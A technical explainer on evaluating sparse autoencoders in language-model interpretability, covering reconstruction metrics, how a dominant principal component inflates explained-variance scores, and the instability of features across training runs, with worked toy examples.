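# Judging sparse autoencoders by reconstruction quality and feature stability

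## What sparse autoencoders are and what evaluators want to know

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one to break those numbers down into parts that a person can understand. It rewrites each vector of numbers as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into processes that people can follow. SAEs grew quickly, and in 2024 *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues) reported one with 16 million directions, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4. Training an SAE is now fairly routine, but it is much harder to tell whether its directions mean anything.

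### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for the token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the activation in the main channel between layers has 512 entries.

In layers where a network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, researchers call the entries neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Nobody can say what such a neuron represents in a way that helps to explain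 the model.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. It assumes that a model represents each feature of its input (a language, a topic, a tone) as a direction in the space of activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. If few features are present at any one time, a network can give each feature its own direction with only a little interference. In one demonstration, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, it represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two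 opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In symbols, the hypothesis is that an activation $x$ with $n$ entries has the form

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j ,$$

where the $f_j$ are feature directions, $m$ is much larger than $n$, and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero for any given token. Polysemantic neurons then follow from counting. With more features than neurons, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) puts it, the pigeonhole principle rules out a neuron for every feature.

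The reverse inference, from polysemanticity to superposition, is weaker. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition, in which there is one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss drops to about 0.7, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that it was very unclear how much of their toy results would carry over to real networks.

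### How an SAE rewrites an activation

If activations really are sparse sums of this kind, one can try to work backwards from a large number of them to the directions. Mathematicians know the problem as sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap approximate way of solving it. It has two parts, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write as

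$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation into a longer list of numbers, one for each learned feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each remaining number by that feature's decoder direction, which is a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds up the results. The full set of decoder directions is the SAE's dictionary. In the basic design, training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

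$$L(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. This penalty pushes the autoencoder towards having few nonzero feature values and keeping them small.

Suppose a toy autoencoder has two dimensions and three learned features, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, with a bias of −0.2 for each, and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the decoder bias is zero.

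The activation (3, 1) has dot products of 3, 1 and −2.6 with the three directions. The biases lower these to 2.8, 0.8 and −2.8, and the ReLU sets the last to zero. Two features are active, and the decoder returns 2.8 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (2.8, 0.8). The squared error is 0.08, the penalty is 0.4 × 3.6 = 1.44, and the loss is 1.52. A different activation, (−1.2, −1.6), activates only the third feature, at 1.8, and is reconstructed as (−1.08, −1.44) with a squared error of 0.04. The average number of active features over these two tokens, written L0, is 1.5.

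Both reconstructions fall a little short, and the loss function is the reason. A perfect copy of (3, 1) would need feature values of 3 and 1, and would cost 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is more than 1.52. The L1 penalty rewards the SAE for understating what it sees. Much of the later work on SAE design has tried to keep the sparsity and lose this side effect. Five designs come up again and again:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the design of the toy case. It discourages activity through the loss and leaves the number of active features free.
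- TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, has no L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest feature values for each token. With k = 1, the activation (3, 1) would lose its smaller part altogether.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, complex tokens can have more active features than simple ones. A budget of three for the two toy activations would allot two to (3, 1) and one to the other. After training, a fixed threshold takes over, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the reason: the result for one input should not depend on whatever else is in the batch.
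- JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each feature. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through at full strength.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each of them to rebuild the activation without the features outside it.

The choice of activation function affects how fairly one can compare two SAEs. Researchers can set L0 directly with TopK and BatchTopK, but with JumpReLU they have to reach a given L0 by trial and error. Leask and colleagues point to published comparisons in which the sparsity levels differed significantly.

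### When two features match

Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Training again with a different seed and everything else unchanged produces a second SAE with its own dictionary. One can't tell directly from the weights whether the two dictionaries contain the same features, because learned features have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that shuffling an SAE's features leaves its function exactly the same. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore count two dictionaries as equivalent if reordering and rescaling the directions of one produces the other.

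Separate training runs rarely agree that neatly, so evaluators use a graded measure, the cosine similarity of two directions:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their length. It is 0.8 between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and 0.6 between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, so a feature with direction (1, 0) in one run would match (0.8, 0.6) in a second run but not (0.6, 0.8). Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test, counting a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights both pass the threshold and both match it to the same feature in the other run.

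The 0.7 threshold is a convention. Leask and colleagues, who compared SAEs of different sizes, used it for GPT-2 but lowered it to 0.4 for Gemma 2. Matching also compares the directions of features, not when they are active. In practice, features with similar directions tend to have similar activity. For a pair of GPT-2 SAEs, Leask and colleagues found a coefficient of determination of 0.87 between similarity of direction and similarity of activity at cosines above 0.5.

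### Four questions about a trained SAE

An evaluator may want to know whether the SAE reconstructs the activations, whether its features recur in a new training run, whether they correspond to true features, and whether they are useful for some task. These questions require different evidence, though people often group them together as SAE "quality".

Reconstruction is the easiest to check, since it takes only the trained SAE and some activations. Checking whether features recur takes at least one more training run and a way to match features across runs. Recurrence is a property of the training procedure, and Song and colleagues warn that highly consistent dictionaries can still yield plausible but unfaithful explanations of the model.

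Correspondence to true features is hard to check. In synthetic data, researchers choose the true feature directions themselves, so they can compare a sparse autoencoder's features against them. In a real language model, the true features are unknown, and researchers haven't settled what would count as one. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans find interpretable, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last, admitted that it was slightly circular, and advised against committing to a definition too early.

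How useful SAE features are depends on the job. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested them on sentences in which a model has to name the person who receives something. They replaced feature values, a few at a time, with values from a sentence containing a different name, and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards those for the new sentence. Moving the predictions a given distance took fewer replacements with SAE features than with directions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. That is an advantage for someone who wants to edit a model, and it would remain one even if a second training run produced different features that worked equally well.

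### How reconstruction and sparsity became the default

Early researchers reasoned, sensibly, from compressed sensing, a theory showing that one can often recover a sparse vector from a lower-dimensional projection of it. If a model's activations are sparse sums, a search for sparse descriptions that rebuild them might well find the model's own directions. Following this reasoning, Cunningham and colleagues posited unknown "ground truth" features and wanted a learned feature close to each one. Their loss function contained only reconstruction error and the L1 penalty, and they cited toy experiments and theory indicating that such a loss can recover the features that generated the data. However, the theory depends on conditions that nobody can fully check on a real model.

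Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, like test loss elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. A measure based on the total information in the autoencoder and its data did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. They relied instead on inspection by hand, how often features fire, reconstruction loss, and toy models with a known answer. Inspection by hand is slow and subjective, toy models differ from real ones, and the team said it did not understand firing rates well enough to get a clear signal of progress from them. Reconstruction error and L0 were objective and took little compute, which probably explains why new designs competed on these two measures.

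Researchers still assumed that optimising reconstruction and sparsity together would yield directions aligned with the model's true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental premise of SAEs. Gao and colleagues had been more careful. They compared designs on reconstruction and sparsity, but said the end goal was to find features useful for applications, and added other tests for this.

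### A unique list or a useful decomposition

How much each of the four questions matters depends on what one wants an SAE for, and researchers disagree about that. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described the two options early on, that either there are true features to find or features are "just a pragmatically useful abstraction".

People who hope that sparse autoencoders can find a model's true features want a list of those features. Leask and colleagues call the units on such a list canonical if they are unique (there is only one such set), complete (the set leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). Such a list is attractive for safety because showing that a model will never lie, for example, would require knowing that no relevant feature is missing.

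The newest argument on this side comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. The argument assumes that some well-behaved dictionary describes every activation exactly, with at most K features at a time, and that the inputs cover the combinations of features richly enough. Under these assumptions, they prove that any smaller well-behaved dictionary that is also exact must sometimes use at least 2K features. They acknowledge that the theorem does not show that real models have such a dictionary, but they report an encouraging test on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with some 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features.

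Sceptics also have evidence. Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs contain features that smaller ones miss, and that features of a large SAE can often be broken down further. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing the size of the SAE to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose found that changing the seed changes the features, and they conclude that an SAE offers a pragmatically useful decomposition. They also raise the possibility that some of what a model represents does not lie along single directions, in which case different runs might approximate it in different ways. SAEs can still be useful on this view. *Position* (2025), for example, argues for using them to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for.

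A feature that fails to recur across training runs is a serious problem for anyone who wants the unique list of features, because two different lists cannot both be the only one. It may matter much less to someone who wants a useful decomposition, but it still matters somewhat. Song and colleagues point out that when many projects share one SAE and the explanations attached to its features, their results all depend on the chance outcomes of a single training run. For a one-off application, they accept that the computing budget may be better used for longer training than for a second seed.

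## Scoring a single trained autoencoder

An evaluator with only one trained SAE can measure how closely it reconstructs activations and how much worse the language model predicts when it uses the reconstructions, but can't tell whether the SAE's features would recur in another training run. Both scores take little compute and vary little when repeated, but they are averages, so a few unusual tokens or one very large direction can account for nearly all of a score.

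### Reconstruction error and explained variance

The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE), the squared distance between an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, averaged over many tokens from outside the training data. The toy autoencoder with three features had squared errors of 0.08 and 0.04 on its two tokens, so its MSE is 0.06. That number is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation and reconstruction were ten times as long, the MSE would be 6, but the SAE would be no worse.

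The usual remedy is to divide by the variance of the activations, meaning their mean squared distance from their own average $\bar{x}$. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1-\text{FVU}.$$

The two toy activations, (3, 1) and (−1.2, −1.6), average to (0.9, −0.3), and each lies at a squared distance of 6.1 from that average. The FVU is 0.06/6.1, or about 1%, so the explained variance is about 99%. Always returning the average would give an FVU of exactly 1, and a bad SAE can score above 1.

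The same quantity goes by several names. *Mind the Tail* (2026) treats "normalized MSE" and FVU as synonyms, and Gao and colleagues normalise their errors the same way. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance rather than raw error as its main measure of reconstruction because of the scale problem, and reports a value of 0.9978.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes explained variance from the variance of the error in each dimension, which ignores any constant part of the error. If every reconstruction were off by the same vector, that formula would give 100%, while the formula above would give less. The difference is trivial in the toy case (99.05% against 99.02%), but it can be larger in other cases.

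### The rise in loss, and the importance of one feature

Explained variance weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, but the model may depend heavily on directions along which they vary little. Evaluators therefore also run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and record how much its next-token prediction loss rises. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this increase the delta LM loss and uses it as the main measure of fidelity and explained variance as the secondary one.

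Many papers rescale the rise in loss to a percentage. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight SAE tests, give the formula for the "loss recovered" as

$$\frac{H^{*}-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^{*}$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ its loss when the evaluator replaces the activation with zeros. Zeroing an activation in the main channel wrecks the model, so $H_0$ is very high and almost any SAE looks good beside it. With a normal loss of 3, a loss of 13 after zeroing and a loss of 3.5 with the SAE, the loss recovered is 95%, even though half a unit of loss is a great deal for a language model. Gao and colleagues give a real case. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but the remaining damage left a loss typical of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.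 They recommend reporting the compute figure, which seems right to me only in a narrow sense for outsiders, since it requires a scaling curve that few people have.

The loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token, so two very different sets of predictions can have the same loss. Gao and colleagues therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

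Reconstruction error and the language model's loss usually rise and fall together. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the SAE's size, the rise in loss followed a clean power law in the MSE. But at the same MSE, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than other designs did.

The same substitution can score individual features. The evaluator runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction, sets one feature to zero, and records how much further the loss rises. This is the feature's ablation importance:

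$$I_j = \text{loss}(\hat{x}\text{ without feature }j) - \text{loss}(\hat{x}).$$

Researchers use it to decide which few of thousands of features to examine closely, for example when tracing how a model arrives at an answer.

### What makes two scores comparable

More active features give a better reconstruction almost automatically. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained otherwise identical GPT-2 SAEs with 32, 64 and 128 active features, and the FVU fell from 0.83% to 0.68% to 0.51%. Comparing SAEs with different L0 therefore mostly measures the difference in sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues advise training each design at several sparsity levels, with L0 between 20 and 200, and comparing whole curves.

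A larger dictionary also makes low error easier to reach, so Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare MSE across dictionary sizes. In the limit, an infinitely large SAE with one active feature could have a direction for every possible activation, which would let it reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything.

The meaning of an explained variance score depends on the layer, because variance is distributed differently across directions at each depth. Delisle and Tan found that in Pythia-160M, one direction holds 10% of the variance after the first layer and 93% after the fifth. An explained variance of 93% would therefore be a real achievement after the first layer, but could come from a single direction after the fifth.

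Evaluation data can affect the score just as much. Delisle and Tan scored one released Pythia-160M SAE on text in 128-token pieces and again on 2,049-token contexts. The FVU was 2.4% on the short pieces and 11.9% on the long ones, probably because short pieces contain a larger share of early tokens, many of which have enormous activations that inflate the variance in the FVU's denominator.

Reconstruction error is unusually steady under matched conditions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and tested which of 34 metrics could distinguish them. Only seven clearly did, and four of those were reconstruction metrics. By contrast, one common setting of the Targeted Probe Perturbation test averaged 0.094 on a fixed SAE, and two single scores had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable.

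The measure's steadiness helps explain why people keep using it, but Chanin also points out that a perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than their rivals but separate concepts much better, so they call the curve of error against sparsity "necessary but not sufficient". *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed on synthetic data that even at equal L0, the SAE with the lower error can be the one with the wrong features.

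### How rare features vanish from the score

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000 and there carries a tenth of the variance, and suppose that all tokens lie about equally far from the average. An SAE that lacks the feature loses a tenth of the variance on that one token and nothing elsewhere. Its FVU rises by

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

If an SAE misses a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 and carries 10% of the variance there, its explained variance falls only from 90% to 89.9999%. Missing a thousand such features would lower it by a tenth of a percentage point, as would missing one dull feature that is active on every tenth token and carries 1% of the variance there. The rise in loss has the same weakness. If missing the rare feature adds a full unit of loss on the one token where it is active, the average loss rises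 by only 0.00001.

Rare features can be highly interpretable. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), a feature for an elevated hemidiaphragm (half of the diaphragm sitting too high) was active on 159 of 500,000 samples. Its description predicted where it was active with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. If the feature accounted for a tenth of the variance on those samples, losing it would lower overall explained variance by about 0.003 percentage points. The study found no correlation between how often a feature is active and how interpretable it is, so rare features that barely affect the average error may be as interpretable as common ones.

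Training has the same bias as scoring because the SAE is trained to lower its average error. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) found that SAEs favour frequent concepts under standard training, and that giving the worst errors extra weight in the loss reduced the error on rare tokens.

The remaining error also contains structure. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. An evaluator who treats an unexplained 5% as noise may be overlooking structure that the SAE consistently fails to capture.

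### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

A few directions can dominate an average as easily as frequent features can. Sun et al., in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a very few entries in a model's activations are far larger than the rest, by a factor of up to 100,000. These entries stay nearly constant whatever the input, and the model relies on them as fixed bias terms. They also draw attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, towards the tokens where they occur.

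Delisle and Tan studied how this affects SAE scores by training TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layers of ten language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, mostly with five seeds per model. In these layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most.

Their central equation follows from Pythagoras. Split the error $e = x-\hat{x}$ into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole:

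$$\lVert e\rVert^2 = \lVert e_{\text{PC1}}\rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\text{rest}}\rVert^2 .$$

The variance splits in the same way. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the total variance $V$, then $w_1V$ lies along PC1 and $(1-w_1)V$ lies outside it. Dividing the average of each error term by $V$, and writing each as an FVU of its own part, gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} .$$

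The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, and error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.888%, so only 0.112% of the variance lies outside PC1. The total FVU is 0.037%, which is an explained variance of 99.96%. Dividing 0.037 by 0.112 gives 0.33, so the SAE misses 33% of the variance outside PC1. Delisle and Tan say the total FVU understates this error by a factor of about 890. The unrounded values give 891.5, while the rounded values of 33% and 0.04% give 825.

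A baseline that reconstructs PC1 exactly and returns the mean for every other component would explain 99.888% of Qwen's variance without any sparse features. The SAE explains 99.963%, which is 0.075 percentage points more.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance | Missed outside PC1 | Top 50 matched | All features matched | Top 50 matched after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
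| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 46.6% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 62.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 66.2% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 47.8% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 87.0% | 58.1% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 92.0% | 58.1% | 94.5% |

The table gives results from Delisle and Tan for six of the ten models. Matches are between decoder directions at the usual threshold of 0.7, and the top 50 are the features with the highest ablation importance. Qwen has the highest explained variance of the six but the worst reconstruction outside PC1. The two Gemma models have the lowest explained variance but reconstruct better outside PC1 than Pythia-1.4B, Llama or Qwen.

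PC1 is still important to the model. When Delisle and Tan replaced Qwen's PC1 values with their average, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. An SAE has to preserve this direction, but doing so is easy and accounts for nearly all of the score.

### How several features tile one direction

The last columns of the table show that in GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features most important to the model had no match in another run. About 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have had none. This is surprising, because one would expect training to find the most important features every time.

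A small example shows how this can happen. Let PC1 be the direction (1, 0, 0) and take the activation (6, 0, 0). One feature pointing along PC1 can rebuild it with a value of 6. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) can also rebuild it exactly, if each has a value of 5:

$$5\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) + 5\,(0.6,\,-0.8,\,0) = (6,\,0,\,0).$$

The features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) can perfectly reconstruct a signal along the first axis because their components perpendicular to it cancel. A second training run could learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) and reconstruct the signal equally well. The cosine similarity between any feature of the first pair and any feature of the second is 0.36, far below the threshold for a match. Delisle and Tan prove that a signal along a single direction has infinitely many exact solutions of this kind. TopK limits only how many features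 are active, so it does not favor one of these solutions over another.

They call features that share the work in this way tiles. Each of their SAEs had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles had a match in another run. A feature that points almost exactly along PC1 recurs in every run, but half of the ten dictionaries had no such feature. Delisle and Tan report that *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) had already found pairs of frequently active features in SAEs for Gemma that point in opposite directions along PC1. That study concluded that frequently active features have a function in the model and are not training noise.

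The example also shows why tiles rank so high. Removing one feature of the pair changes the reconstruction to (3, −4, 0) or (3, 4, 0). This halves the PC1 signal and adds a false component of size 4 in a direction where both the original activation and the full reconstruction had none. The model's loss rises partly because of this added error. To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top-50 feature and left its PC1 part in place. In four models, that alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

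So a tile's high ablation importance largely reflects the SAE's other features, and is not evidence that the language model uses the tile's direction. Across all features, importance and recurrence had a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19, so the result also does not show that important features are generally unstable.

The choice of ablation also matters. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's nonzero values with other nonzero values of the same feature, without changing the SAE, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 had a match. In Pythia-1.4B the figure was only 27.5%, so a gentler ablation doesn't always solve the problem.

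### What an L1 penalty changed

In the example, a single aligned feature needs a value of 6, while the pair needs 5 + 5 = 10. An L1 penalty penalises the sum of the values, so it favours the aligned feature. TopK removed that penalty to stop SAEs from understating feature values, but this also removed a reason why different runs would learn the same features.

Delisle and Tan added the penalty back to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2. At the strongest setting they tried, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 fell from 64.00 to 63.47 and the FVU outside PC1 fell from 13.94% to 13.87%, both relative changes of less than 1%. An evaluator who looked only at reconstruction and sparsity would have judged the two SAEs equivalent.

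With the penalty, the number of features partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,307 per run, so the penalty did not simply replace the tiles with one clean feature. These features still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now had a match, compared with 3% before. This fits the idea that the penalty makes one solution better than the others, though that solution is more complicated than the two-feature example suggests.

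A stronger penalty is not always better. In Pythia-1.4B, a strong enough penalty raised the share of all features with a match to 92.8%, but L0 fell to about 8 and the SAE left 54% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In another GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training settings, the penalty strength that had worked so well switched off nearly every feature. Anyone who uses the penalty has to retune it for each set-up.

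### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's own correction, which they call bypassing PC1, does not change the sparsity rule. They compute PC1 from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the model.

In the models whose top features had recurred less often than average, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. The loss added by using the SAE fell by 44% in Qwen and by roughly 1–11% in the other models.

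Some of the improvement comes from freeing features that had been representing PC1. On GPT-2 tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features had been at least slightly aligned with PC1, which left almost none for the rest of the activation. The corrected SAE also has one extra number per token, the PC1 component. When Delisle and Tan removed one sparse feature to compensate, the corrected SAEs kept 68% to 80% of the improvement in three models and 99.4% in Qwen.

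For an SAE that is already trained, it is enough to leave out of the importance ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes at most 4% of the features in use, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 had a match. The filtered ranking was also more useful in at least one task, in which Delisle and Tan tried to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, they succeeded in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases with the filtered ranking, and never with the original one. These rates are low, and neither ranking worked in Pythia-160M.

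The correction changes which features rank highest but has little effect on the dictionary as a whole. After it, between 44% and 68% of all features had a match, about the same range as before. In GPT-2 the share fell slightly, from 46.6% to 44.3%. PC1 therefore doesn't explain why the other features differ between runs.

The Gemma models did not have the problem. Their most important features recurred more often than average, and the small gain from the correction for Gemma-2-9B is within the margin of error. The last layer of Pythia-1.4B did not have the problem either. PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance there, and 96% of the top 50 features had a match without the correction.

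Many released SAEs also avoid the scoring problem, because their makers normalise activations or drop extreme ones. For the SAEs Delisle and Tan tested from Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 set, the error outside PC1 was typically only 2% to 5% higher than the reported error. For Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the reported error.

### Checks to run on a reported score

Most of these checks need only the SAE, some activations and a few lines of code.

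1. Find out which formula, which tokens and which version of the activations the score refers to. For one OpenAI SAE for GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total on the original activations and 1.03 times the total on the normalised ones.
2. Measure L0 on the evaluation data instead of copying it from the SAE's label. One Gemma Scope SAE with a label of 107 had an L0 of 118 on Delisle and Tan's text. Then compare it only with SAEs of similar L0 and size, on the same layer and tokens.
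3. Compute PC1's share of the variance and the error outside it. If the SAE rebuilds PC1 well, a single division gives a good estimate. An explained variance of 99% in a layer where PC1 holds 95% means that the SAE misses about a fifth of the rest.
4. Score again without first tokens, and again without the tokens that have extreme activations. Leaving out first tokens cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at 99.7%, so one of these exclusions can't stand in for the other.
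5. Compare the SAE with a simple method that has the same budget. Outside PC1, picking the best 64 principal components for each token missed 36% of GPT-2's variance, against 14% for the SAE. For Qwen the figures were 47% and 32%, a much thinner advantage.
6. Ask for the model's normal loss and its loss with the SAE, not just the percentage recovered.
7. If rare features matter, collect tokens on which the concept in question occurs and compute the error on those alone. Percentiles help with moderately unusual tokens, but even the 99th percentile says nothing about one token in 100,000.
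8. Before interpreting the features with the highest ablation importance, remove those aligned with PC1 and rank the rest again. If the list changes completely, the original one was probably mostly tiles.

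## Why a low reconstruction error does not determine the features

A dictionary with low reconstruction error can describe the activations with few active features, but other dictionaries may do so too. This ambiguity arises with the tiles that share a dominant direction, and also in data where no direction dominates. Mathematicians have found conditions under which only one dictionary fits, so the practical question is how close real SAEs come to meeting them.

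### Two dictionaries for one plane

Suppose activations have two entries and the true features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both features can be active at once, and their values are never negative, so every activation lies in the quarter of the plane between the two directions.

A rival dictionary has directions at −60 and 100 degrees, which are (0.500, −0.866) and (−0.174, 0.985). Non-negative sums of these two reach every point between −60 and 100 degrees, which includes the whole quarter where the activations lie. To rebuild an activation (p, q), the rival features need the values

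$$u = 2.88\,p + 0.51\,q, \qquad v = 2.53\,p + 1.46\,q .$$

Neither value can be negative if p and q are not. For the activation (1, 1) they are about 3.39 and 3.99:

$$3.39\,(0.500,\,-0.866) + 3.99\,(-0.174,\,0.985) \approx (1,\,1).$$

Both dictionaries explain 100% of the variance, but only half of their features match at the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. The direction at 100 degrees has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with (0, 1), while the direction at −60 degrees has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with (1, 0).

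Both pairs give zero error with two active features, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 has the same loss for either one. An L1 penalty favors the true pair, whose values sum to 2 for the activation (1, 1), compared with 7.4 for the rival pair. The rival pair has a larger penalty for every other activation too, because its two directions nearly cancel each other and need large values to reconstruct an activation.

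However, this preference for the true pair depends on the data. Suppose the two features always fired together, with neither more than twice as strong as the other. Unit vectors along (2, 1) and (1, 2) would then reconstruct (1, 1) with values that sum to only 1.49. The L1 penalty is lowest for the pair of directions with the smallest angle between them that still encloses the data, and that is the true pair only if each feature sometimes fires alone or almost alone.

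Activations with a single active feature could also distinguish the true dictionary from the rival, because the true dictionary describes (1, 0) with one feature and the rival needs both. If the SAE could use only one feature per token, the rival's best reconstruction of (1, 0) would have a squared error of 0.75. With k = 2, the rival can use both features, so these activations don't distinguish the dictionaries. They would under BatchTopK, which limits the average number of features over many tokens instead of the number for each token. If half of the activations had one active feature and half had two, the true dictionary would need 1.5 features per token on average and the rival would need 2.

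### When only one dictionary fits

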